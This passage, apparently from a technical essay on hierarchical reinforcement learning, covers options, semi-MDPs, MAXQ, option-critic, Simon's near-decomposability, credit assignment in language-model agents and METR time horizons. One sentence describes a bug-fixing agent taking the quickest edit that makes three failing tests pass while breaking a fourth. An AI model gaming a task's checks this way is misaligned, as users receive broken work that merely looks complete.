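where the sum runs over every state s′ in which the option can end. This has the same form as the Bellman equation for single actions, so the standard methods for planning in MDPs still work.

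Suppose each step gives the bug-fixer a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9, and knowing the faulty line is worth 10. The option "find the fault" takes three steps: open the test log, search the code for the function it mentions, and open the file. The discounted rewards for these steps add up to −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The 10 comes after three steps, so at the start it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The option's value is −2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58.

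An option's average duration isn't enough for this calculation. An option that takes one step half the time and five steps the other half also averages three steps, but its value is 4.90. With discounting, finishing two steps early adds more value than finishing two steps late removes, so a semi-MDP needs the joint probabilities of how an option ends and how long it takes.

Sutton and colleagues show how options help planning in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise in one of the other three. Eight options each take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. The planner starts with only the value of the goal, which is in a hallway, and works backwards in rounds. With single moves, accurate values spread by one cell per round, so most cells still had a value of zero after two rounds. With the hallway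 options, every cell had an accurate value by then.

When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could no longer solve the task because none of them ends there, so the planner also needed single moves. A plan made from a restricted set of options may be worse than the best plan made from single actions. But if the models of the options are correct, the agent will on average get exactly the value it planned for.

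Options reduce the number of decisions an agent makes before a distant reward, but not the number of steps. If each option lasts 50 steps, a reward 1,000 steps away is 20 decisions away. Each option still discounts what follows by γ⁵⁰, so the reward is discounted by γ¹⁰⁰⁰, the same as without options.

### Interrupting an option

So far the agent has run every option to its end. Suppose the bug-fixer opens the test log, the first of its three steps, and finds that the log gives the exact file and line. If it continues with the option, it will still search the code before opening the file, which is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Dropping the option and opening the file at once is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so it should switch.

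Sutton and colleagues prove that this kind of switching never lowers the value of any policy over options, whichever state the agent starts from. At every point of a run, the agent compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of ending it and letting the policy choose again, and it ends the option if choosing again has the higher value. Switching strictly raises the value from any state where the agent has some chance of reaching a point at which it would switch.

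To see why, suppose the agent may interrupt only the option it is running now and must run every later option to completion, as before. Runs that never reach a switching point are unchanged, and in the others the agent exchanges a lower value for a higher one (here, 6.2 for 8), so the average can't fall. The same argument applies to each later option in turn, so the average also can't fall when the agent may interrupt options throughout the run.

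The gain at the start depends on how likely the switch is. The value of starting to look for the fault rises from 4.58 to −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 if the log always contains the line, and to 5.39 if it contains the line half the time.

In one experiment, an agent crosses an open space in steps of 0.01, using seven options that each head straight for a landmark. If it runs every option to its end, it touches each landmark on its route and takes 600 steps. If it can interrupt an option to switch to another, it cuts the corners and takes 474. The best possible path takes 425. In another experiment, the agent has to move an object from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2, using one option that stops the object at 1 and another that stops it at 2. Stopping at 1 makes the trip take more than 200 steps, but an agent that switches options before that stop needs 121.

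The guarantee holds only when the values are exact. If the line number in the log is out of date and opening that file is really worth 5, switching loses 1.2. The shortcut also has to be in the model already, because the theorem can't be used to value an opportunity that the model leaves out.

It also ignores the computation needed to reconsider. Sutton and colleagues call interruption "nearly free", which is fair when the agent only has to compare two stored numbers. A language model may have to write out a long chain of reasoning to make the same comparison. Klissarov and colleagues point out that running a skill for many steps spreads the computation used to choose it over those steps, but makes the agent slower to react when conditions change. When deliberation takes a lot of computation, an agent may do better by reconsidering only occasionally.

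An evaluator could use this difference to test which model fits an agent by putting the exact line number in the log. An agent that still searches the code behaves as if it runs its options to the end, while one that opens the file at once behaves as if it interrupts them. The search wastes a step, but the options framework describes both agents equally well.

### Learning inside an option

An agent usually has to learn the values of its options from experience. A common method is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of the value of each action in each state and corrects it after every step. The simplest version for options waits until an option ends, then makes one correction to its estimated value in the state where it started, based on the total reward and the elapsed time. The agent therefore makes only one correction for a 300-step option and none for an option that never ends.

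Sutton and colleagues also give a method that learns during the option. After each step, with reward R and next state s′, the estimate Q(s, o) moves part of the way towards

R + γU(s′, o), where U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) max Q(s′, o′)

U is the value of arriving in s′ with option o still running. With probability 1 − β(s′) the option continues, and otherwise the agent picks the best available option o′. In the bug-fixing example, the target for the last step is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Once the agent has learned this, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 for the middle step and −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58 for the first step. The agent can learn something at all three states from a single run.

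The agent can apply the same correction to every option that would have taken the same action, including options it isn't running. If "write a bug report" would also begin by opening the log, the agent learns about that option too. In the four-room grid, an agent that only made random single moves learned the values of the hallway options without ever selecting one. Sutton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the options' internal policies are deterministic, and the options depend only on the current state. An option with a time limit doesn't meet the last condition, so the agent may have to run it to the end to learn about it.

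An agent can also improve an option's internal policy. The designer sets a subgoal by giving each possible ending a value, for example 1 for the intended hallway and 0 for the other exit, and the agent learns to reach the endings with higher values. Sutton and colleagues leave open where subgoals should come from.

### Managers, partial programs and subtasks

Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, divide long decisions differently, by arranging learning programs in a chain of command. They split a maze into quarters, split each quarter into quarters again, and assign a manager to each region. A manager can tell the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current region, but only the lowest level moves through the maze.

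In Dayan and Hinton's feudal system, each manager rewards the level below for obeying orders, even when an order was a mistake. A sub-manager that disobeys gets no reward, even if it happens to achieve what its manager was trying to do. Lower levels can therefore become good at moving around before the system has found the goal. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning but later overtook it, and the same thing happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal.

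Managers also see the maze only at their own level of detail. This reduces what they have to learn, but two situations that look identical to a manager can then lead to different results, so the Markov assumption fails at the upper levels. Dayan and Hinton warn that this can make a problem insoluble. In the bug-fixing case, a manager that receives only the message "tests still failing" can't distinguish a nearly finished repair from a hopeless one. (For all the talk of managers, this is still one agent with one outside source of reward, and a team of separate agents raises further difficulties.)

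In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell have the designer write an incomplete program instead. At each point, the program takes an action, calls another program, stops and returns control, or leaves a choice for the agent to learn. In their example, a robot in a hallway meets an obstacle. The program specifies how to back away from the obstacle and how to follow the wall around it, but leaves the robot to learn which to do.

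The agent only has to learn what to do at these choice points. Parr and Russell prove that the choice points form a semi-MDP, and that solving it gives the best policy the program permits. On a maze with about 3,600 states, an agent with such a program learned as much in 270,000 iterations as ordinary Q-learning did in 9 million. Parr and Russell attribute the speedup to the knowledge in the program. Many harnesses for language models have a similar structure. For example, a harness might run the tests after every edit but let the model decide what to edit.

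In MAXQ, which Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, introduces, the designer specifies subtasks and the agent learns how to do them. For each subtask, the designer says when it ends, which actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and how desirable each ending is. The value of calling a smaller subtask a while working on subtask i then splits into two parts:

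Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the expected reward from doing a, and C is the expected reward from finishing i afterwards.

In Dietterich's example, a taxi loses 1 for every action and earns 20 for delivering a passenger. Fetching the passenger takes one move and one pickup, for a value of −2. Delivering them takes seven moves and one putdown, which with the 20 for delivery gives 12, so the total is 10. The destination doesn't affect how to fetch the passenger, so the fetching subtask can ignore it, and the agent can use the same fetching policy for every trip.

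### When good subtasks make a bad whole

Learning each subtask separately can reduce the total reward an agent earns, and Dietterich explains why by distinguishing two kinds of optimal policy. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most total reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. A recursively optimal policy uses the best policy for each subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks below it.

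In his example of the difference, a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal in the next room in as few moves as possible. The goal is 2 moves beyond the room's upper exit and 6 moves beyond its lower one. Suppose the robot starts 3 moves from the upper exit and 2 from the lower. If the subtask is "leave the room", the best policy for that subtask is to take the lower exit, and the whole trip takes 8 moves. Going through the upper exit would take 5. The 8-move trip is therefore recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

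The designer can fix this by giving the exits values of −2 and −6, which makes the upper exit better even within the subtask (−3 − 2 = −5, against −2 − 6 = −8). But these values describe the next room, so the designer has to know something about the rest of the task to specify the subtask. Dietterich accepts recursive optimality anyway, because a subtask is easier to reuse if its solution doesn't depend on what comes afterwards.

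A small change to the definitions can cause a worse failure. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. If both endings count as success, the robot heads for the nearest one, which from most positions is a door. It goes back to the first room, whose subtask sends it to the second room again, and it never reaches the goal.

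Repairing the calendar bug can go wrong in a similar way. If the repair subtask ends when the three failing tests pass, the agent will prefer the quickest edit that makes them pass, even if a slower one would have avoided breaking the fourth test. A recursively optimal model predicts this poor result on the whole job and shows that the subtask's definition causes it.

### Learning when to stop

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) describe a way to learn options without subgoals in *The Option-Critic Architecture*. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent uses the reward for the complete task to learn each option's internal policy, its stopping condition and how to choose among the options. It adjusts the parameters of each policy and stopping condition slightly in the direction that raises the expected return. An option therefore has no separate measure of success that could conflict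 with the larger task, as "leave the room" did.

The rule for stopping is close to the interruption theorem. It depends on an option's advantage:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

This advantage is the value of continuing with option o minus the expected value of choosing again. In the bug-fixing example, if the agent would now choose the shortcut, the advantage of continuing the search is 6.2 − 8 = −1.8. Because the advantage is negative, the learning rule raises the probability of stopping in that state; a positive advantage would lower it. Interruption ends the option immediately, whereas option-critic makes the agent more likely to end it the next time it reaches that state. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies this rule to mixture-of-experts models, which are neural networks that use only some of their parts for any given input.

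Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four-room grid. After 1,000 episodes they moved the goal, and the agent recovered faster than two agents that learned only single moves. Its options tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had programmed it to treat doorways as useful. This is good evidence that sensible stopping points can emerge from the task reward, at least in a small world where the agent can practise for a thousand episodes. A software agent usually gets only one attempt at a bug, so it has to learn its options in earlier training.

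### Where options come from now

Klissarov and colleagues sort methods of discovering options by whether they use the agent's own experience, existing recordings of behaviour, or foundation models (large models, such as language models, already trained on a great deal of data).

Some methods that use the agent's own experience look for bottlenecks, which are states the agent must pass through to reach large parts of the environment. The agent builds a graph that links states one step apart. It might then count how often each state lies on the shortest path between two others, and create an option for reaching the states with the highest counts. In the four-room grid, these states are the doorways. For the bug-fixer, reproducing the bug is probably a bottleneck, since most successful repairs pass through it. But the method needs states that recur, and if the state includes every file and log,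 different runs may never reach the same one.

Spectral methods use the overall shape of the same kind of graph. They calculate eigenvectors of a matrix that represents the graph. Each eigenvector assigns a number e(s) to every state s, and in the most useful eigenvectors these numbers change slowly from one end of the environment to the other. An option's reward for moving from s to s′ is e(s′) − e(s). In a long corridor where the numbers rise from left to right, this reward teaches the agent to walk the length of the corridor, which it would rarely do by choosing single moves at random. Neural networks can now approximate these numbers without building the graph, and Klissarov and colleagues report successful uses in 3D navigation and Atari games.

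Skill chaining learns a sequence of options backwards from the goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal, along with its initiation set, the states from which that option usually succeeds. Those states become the target of the next option, and so on until the chain reaches the starting point. The agent has to reach the goal at least once, by exploring or by following a demonstration, before it can learn the first option.

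A further group of methods looks for options that have clearly different effects. The agent picks a skill z at random and runs it, while a second network tries to guess which skill it was from the states visited. The skill's reward in state s is

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of having picked it. With eight equally likely skills, a state that lets the network guess correctly with probability 0.5 earns log(0.5/0.125), or about 1.39. A state that gives no clue earns zero. The agent learns varied behaviour in this way without any task at all, but nothing in the formula favours behaviour that anyone will need.

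When recordings of behaviour already exist, an agent can infer which skills would explain them, or treat the states they reach as if they had been subgoals. Researchers also use language models to judge an agent's behaviour, write a reward function as code, or choose actions directly. An option can then have a name in ordinary language, and a line in an agent's plan such as "reproduce the bug" might serve as one. To be a full option, it also needs a stopping condition, which is obvious for "reproduce the bug". Two runs of the same agent may stop at very different points if the line is "clean up the code", because it has no obvious stopping condition.

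Researchers have not agreed on what makes a set of options good. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering options can take more experience and computation than solving the task without them, so it may be worthwhile only when the agent reuses them. Whether hierarchy helps in practice also depends on how well a task divides into parts. Klissarov and colleagues also argue that hierarchy lies in how an agent defines and learns its behaviour, and not necessarily in its architecture. A single neural network may have options that exist only implicitly in its parameters. We therefore can't tell whether the options framework fits a language-model agent by checking whether its harness contains a planner and a list of skills.

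### What options keep from the short-horizon model

Options let an agent choose between courses of action as well as single actions, so a decision can last one step or several hundred. The rest of the short-horizon model stays the same.

Subgoals and orders from managers may guide learning, but the original MDP's single reward still measures the value of the result. Options therefore don't help model a team with a spending limit, whose preferences no single reward can express.

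The options framework also still has a single decision-maker, which runs one option at a time and chooses the next when that option ends. If the bug-fixer hands the database to a colleague and meanwhile works on the time-zone function, a modeler must treat either the colleague as part of the environment or the pair as one agent.

The set of single actions stays fixed as well. Every option is carried out through those actions, so options can't produce a result that single actions couldn't. An agent with unlimited time to plan would do just as well without options, which is why 425 steps remains the lower limit in the landmark experiment. If someone installs a new debugging tool halfway through a project, the agent faces a different MDP, and the values it calculated for the old one may no longer be correct.

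Finally, the semi-MDP assumes that options end, because the agent chooses a new option only when the current one ends. "Fix this bug" fits this assumption, but "keep the calendar program working" may go on for years. A modeller can divide the maintenance into weekly checks, each of which ends, but must then decide what information the state should carry from one week to the next.

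## When can a long task be split into levels?

The job of maintaining the calendar program can be split into two levels if a page of notes holds everything that one weekly check needs to pass on to the next. A detailed model then covers the steps within a week, and a coarse model covers how each week leads to the next. But if next month's work depends on something missing from the notes, the coarse model will predict badly, however good the detailed model is.

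In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon explains when such a split is possible. He calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak. His example is a building with perfect insulation around the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those within each room will be at almost the same temperature after several hours, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the temperature will be almost the same throughout the building.

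For the first few hours, we can predict the temperatures in one room while ignoring the other rooms. After that, one thermometer per room is enough, in any cubicle. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961) shows more generally that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with a slower system that has one variable for each subsystem.

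### A chain with two blocks

The same thing can happen in a Markov chain, which is what an MDP becomes once the agent's policy is fixed. Suppose the agent fixing the calendar bug works on either the time-zone function or the database, and at each step it either reads or edits. Each row below gives the probabilities for its next step.

| Now | Time zone, reading | Time zone, editing | Database, reading | Database, editing |
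|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time zone, reading | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Time zone, editing | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Database, reading | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Database, editing | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

The two time-zone rows are identical, so after a single step it makes no difference whether the agent began by reading or editing. The difference between the two parts of the program lasts much longer, because the agent switches parts with a probability of only 0.01 per step. If p is the probability that it is working on the time-zone function now, the probability at the next step is

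0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.98(p − 0.5)

The distance from 0.5 therefore shrinks by 2% per step and halves in about 34 steps. An agent that starts on the time-zone function has a 75% chance of working on it 34 steps later, whether it started by reading or by editing. For predictions on this timescale, we only need to know which block, or part of the program, the agent is working on.

### When the block isn't enough

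Now suppose that, instead of reading and editing, the states within each block are "has a promising lead" and "has no lead". An agent with a lead switches to the other part of the program with probability 0.001 per step, and an agent without one switches with probability 0.019. The two-level model can still work. If leads come and go at random at every step, the agent has a lead half the time, and its chance of switching is still 0.01 at every step after the first.

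The block model fails if agents rarely gain or lose leads during a run. Suppose they almost never do, and half of all runs start with a lead. The model predicts that the agent will go 300 steps without switching in 5% of runs (0.99³⁰⁰). The true figure is 37%, because agents with a lead go much longer without switching. An agent that hasn't switched after 100 steps probably has a lead, so its chance of switching at the next step is only about 0.0035, compared with 0.01 at the start of a run. The chance of switching therefore depends on how long the agent has been in the block, which violates the Markov assumption.

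Adding the lead to the state repairs the model. The original model wrongly treated "lead" and "no lead" as one block, even though the agent hardly ever moves between them. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) shows that the accuracy of the approximation depends on how readily the agent moves between states within each block, as well as on how weakly the blocks interact, so a block that could almost be split into separate smaller blocks is a poor unit for the coarse model.

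*Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies nonlinearity as another problem for near-decomposability. In a linear system, a small influence has a proportionally small effect. In software, one wrong character in a settings file can stop every part of a program, even if the parts normally interact very little. Economists have extended the main results to at least one class of nonlinear systems, but this is little help with software failures of that kind.

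Simon concedes that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but argues that such systems are common in nature, partly because complex things evolve faster when they can form from stable parts. He also considers whether they only seem common because we fail to notice or understand systems that don't divide neatly. Tests of AI agents may have a similar bias toward tasks that split into checkable pieces, since those are easier to grade.

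### What this means for a project

In a project, the blocks are subtasks, and the coarse model includes only what one subtask passes to the next. This model works only if a short summary of each subtask's result contains everything later subtasks need. It also requires that mistakes either affect only the subtask where they occur or are found before other work depends on them.

Moving the calendar program's records to a new database meets these conditions fairly well. The agent exports the old records, converts the dates, loads the results and switches the program over. Each stage depends on the one before it, but only a file passes between them, and the agent can check it by counting the records and comparing a sample with the originals. Once the file is correct, nobody needs to know how many attempts the conversion took. If a check fails, the agent repeats one stage.

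Finding out why appointments vanish a few times a month may violate all three conditions. Suppose that on the first day the agent notices that one server's clock is slow, decides this is irrelevant, and writes "storage checked, no fault found". Two weeks later it discovers that appointments vanish when two phones save changes at almost the same moment. The slow clock would explain this, but the agent left it out of the summary. Because of the mistaken "no fault found", the agent has also not looked at the storage system again in those two weeks. Like the lead in the Markov chain, the clock's error changes slowly, affects what happens next and is missing from the coarse state.

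Some information, such as a project's budget or date format, matters to every subtask, so a modeller should include it in the state at both levels. Simon notes a similar exception in economics, where most industries trade heavily with only a few others but consumer spending is strongly linked to nearly all of them.

Simon also has a parable that illustrates why it helps if mistakes stay local. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption costs him only the unit in his hands. If each part carries a 1% risk of interruption, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. (This ignores some of the time Hora spends on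 units he completes. Including it brings the ratio down to about 2,000, which is still ruinous for Tempus.)

Hora's advantage depends on finished units staying intact. If an agent marks a subtask complete when it contains an undetected error, that unit isn't stable, and the agent may later have to take apart everything it built on top of it.

### Learning from a single score

Another of Simon's examples shows the value of feedback on intermediate results. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, they would need about 500.

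An agent that receives only one score at the end of a long task gets no feedback on individual steps. It faces the credit-assignment problem, which is to work out which actions were responsible for the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem in language models. Agent runs often last from 10 to more than 100 turns, and the average was about 64 in one experiment on software repair. Some common training methods give every action in a run the same credit. If a 64-turn run fails because of one bad command at turn 3, the 63 good turns receive the same penalty as the bad one. Over many runs, good actions should still receive more credit than bad ones because they appear more often in successes, but the signal gets weaker as runs get longer.

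Splitting the task would help if each subtask had its own reliable score, such as a click, but such scores are often unavailable. Zhang examined 42 of the papers in full for six kinds of difficulty. Of the 42, 32 propose methods that try to address the fact that intermediate steps are hard to verify, more than for any other difficulty.

Another approach is to go back to a saved state and try a different action:

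credit for action a = average result after a − average result after the alternative

Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased estimate if both attempts start from the same fully restored state and continue in the same way. Restoring only the conversation text isn't enough, because the files, servers and other hidden parts of the environment may differ.

Zhang gives a small mathematical example of how badly text alone can mislead. In terms of the bug-fixer, suppose a hidden setting is on in half of all runs. The agent restarts the server in exactly those runs, although its record up to that point looks the same in every run. All the runs succeed. One possibility is that restarting always works and not restarting would have failed whenever the setting was on, so restarting raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. Another is that not restarting always works and restarting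 would have failed whenever the setting was off, so restarting lowers the success rate by 50 points. Both possibilities produce the same records, so we can't tell from such records, however many we have, whether restarting helps or hurts.

This matters for agent models as well as for training. A POMDP can easily represent the example, but a model that treats the text record as the complete state can't, because the record lacks some of the necessary information. Dividing the record into subtasks doesn't add that information.

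### Why hierarchical agents learn better

Hierarchical agents sometimes learn tasks that single-level agents can't, but this alone doesn't show that the tasks have levels that the agents have found. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested this inference in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot moves through a maze or pushes a block. In their best hierarchical agent, an upper level picked a new target position every 10 steps and a lower level moved the robot's joints to reach it. This agent did well, while single-level agents made almost no progress.

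Nachum and colleagues then trained a single-level agent on a mixture of its own experience (70%) and the hierarchical agent's (30%). When it also learned from rewards summed over three steps, it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the other. They also tried two exploration methods in which a single-level agent keeps to one behaviour for several steps at a time. Each matched the hierarchical agent on all but one task. So hierarchy helped mainly by making the robot explore better.

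The study covered only a few designs and did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks. It still shows that an agent's success with a hierarchy is weak evidence that a model of the task needs levels.

Hierarchy also helps agents that don't explore, so exploration can't fully explain its benefits. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely on recorded behaviour, with up to a billion steps for each of four simulated robot tasks. None of four standard methods could solve all the tasks, and all four failed completely on one that required rearranging eight cubes. Much larger neural networks didn't fix this. The same methods generally did well with fewer cubes or a smaller puzzle, so Park and colleagues suspected that the number of steps was the problem.

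Many of these methods estimate the value of a state from their own estimate for a later state, so errors can accumulate as values are passed back from the goal. Park and colleagues isolated this effect with a combination lock, a row of up to 4,096 states in which the correct button moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. In the longest lock, a method that works back one step at a time has to pass values along 4,096 times, while one that adds up the rewards for 64 steps at a time does so only 64 times. If every pass added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the errors would total about 410 and 6.4, respectively. In the experiment, the one-step method's performance fell faster as the lock got longer, and its errors grew with a state's distance from the goal.

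The combination lock is exactly an MDP, and the MDP determines the correct value of every state. The one-step method fails because it can't learn those values accurately, even though the standard model describes the task perfectly. The 64-step method doesn't split the task into levels, since the agent still chooses one action at a time.

Park and colleagues also tested agents with two levels, where the upper level chooses a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and the lower level chooses actions to reach it. On the cube task, two such methods succeeded 20% of the time after a million of the planned five million training updates, while the single-level methods were still at zero. Almost all of this success came from one of the five target arrangements. The researchers' two-level method, SHARSA, and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered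 them all.

The cube result shows more about the structure of the task than the combination lock does. A cube usually stays where the robot puts it, so later moves depend on where the cubes are but not on how they got there. The task is similar to the database project in this way, and an agent loses little by considering one cube at a time.

*HiMAC* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents. A planner writes a blueprint with subgoals, and an executor carries it out. Training alternates between the two, because a planner can't easily learn which subgoals work while the executor's abilities keep changing. In terms of options (courses of action that the agent chooses as a unit), the planner's semi-MDP changes whenever the executor learns something.

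HiMAC outperformed other training and prompting methods on household tasks, online shopping and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Sokoban is a hard test for any method based on subgoals because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so a mistake on one subgoal can make later ones impossible. The results are good evidence for the training method. They would also be evidence for a two-level agent model if the blueprint helped an observer predict the agent's later actions.

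A coarser description can also make a task harder. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, gave 16 language models either a list of every possible action or a shorter list of templates to fill in, such as "move [object] to [object]". In a household simulator with about 35 possible actions, the average success rate was 33.4 percentage points higher with the full list. In a science simulator with about 500, templates raised the average score by 8.1 points, although three of the models did worse with them. Adding irrelevant actions to the household list also reduced performance, but more slowly for models that were better at planning. Each template still produces a single action, so using templates shortens the list of choices without shortening the task. The results therefore apply to how choices should be presented to a model, not to whether long tasks have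 levels.

### Replacing the record with a task state

Most language-model agents keep one growing record of their work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with an explicit list of requirements, files and established facts. At the start of each round, a manager reads this list and defines one subtask. An executor does the subtask without seeing the detailed record of earlier rounds. An auditor, which cannot change anything, then inspects the files or the screen and reports what the executor actually accomplished. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. The harness throws away the executor's record.

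Splitting a project this way works only if the list contains everything that later subtasks need and the auditor catches mistakes before other work depends on them.

Ma and colleagues tested it on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line. Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 51.8% of the tasks with an ordinary harness and 80.7% with the manager and auditor added around that same harness. The success rate also rose from 69.7% to 77.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 2.8% to 8.3% on the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0. On OSWorld, however, the two systems also operated the computer in different ways, so the manager and auditor may not account for all of the gain.

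In one WeaveBench task, a dialog box in a network-analysis program stopped responding. The ordinary agent noticed this but kept returning to the box for more than 400 steps. In the new harness, the task state recorded the failed attempt and the evidence still missing, so later executors looked for that evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

The language model was the same in both conditions, so these gains come mainly from the engineering around it. A short, verified state was evidently a good enough summary in most cases, because discarding the other records should have seriously hurt performance if later work had often depended on their details. But the harness also provided independent checks, up to 25 rounds of work and, on WeaveBench, 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the split itself.

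The gains were smaller when the difficulty was in a single step, and performance on some short analytical tasks in Terminal-Bench fell. Ma and colleagues explain that an auditor can detect a wrong answer but can't give the model an ability it lacks.

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of splitting from the effect of checking by comparing four versions of its harness on 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a topic and writing a report on it. The scores below are out of 100, with the average time per task in brackets.

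| | No final check | Final check and repair |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous task | 77.1 (28 minutes) | 80.4 (30 minutes) |
| Split into subtasks | 80.4 (38 minutes) | 82.1 (54 minutes) |

Checking alone helped as much as splitting alone and took much less extra time. Doing both was slightly better than either, but with only 104 tasks, a difference of 1.7 points could easily be chance. The simplest version beat the complete one on 12 of the tasks.

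Zheng and colleagues warn that completing every subtask doesn't guarantee that the result is what the user asked for, so their final check compares the result with the original request. Dietterich's robot had the same problem when it left the room by the nearest exit and ended up with a longer trip.

All four versions of OneDayAgent used compressed memory, because the agent couldn't finish its tasks without it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the summaries left out anything important. An observer could test this by keeping the full record and predicting how each subtask will turn out, first from the summary alone and then from the summary and the full record. If the record improves the predictions, the summary is missing something that still matters, and the project doesn't split where the harness has split it.

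## Does reliability per step predict success on long tasks?

The simplest way to predict how a long task will turn out is to ignore the record. Suppose the calendar bug-fixer has the same small chance of ruining the job at every step, whatever has happened so far, and never repairs a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Its half-life is about 69 steps, meaning that however many steps it has already completed correctly, it has about a 50% chance of completing the next 69.

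Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general rule. The number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, is about 7 steps at 90% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% raises the half-life from 69 steps to 138, even though it looks trivial on a test of single steps.

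In the terms of the earlier models, this is a Markov chain with two states, "on track" and "failed", in which an agent that has failed cannot recover. Such a short description of an agent would be useful if it were even roughly right.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Researchers can test the prediction on real tasks using METR's time horizons, which measure tasks in human working time. To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and gives them the same instructions as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

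METR then launches six independent runs of the agent on each task, checks suspicious runs for cheating, and scores every run as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a logistic curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

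METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 onwards. Using a larger set of 228 tasks introduced in January 2026, METR found doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If each agent failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, a doubling time of 89 days would mean that this rate halves every 89 days.

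The trend is more certain than the estimate for any one model. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% when METR changed its set of tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and *How to game the METR plot* criticizes it for having only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, which mattered most in 2025. These problems have little effect on a trend that runs from seconds to hours, but they matter a lot for extrapolating it. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss shows that four reasonable statistical models fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

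### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, measured in human working time.

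Ord's account explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by doing one day's work twice. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord also saw the constant hazard as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

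The hypothesis has a simple test. If the chance of success after time t is 2^(−t/h), then an 80% success rate requires 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, so

t/h = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

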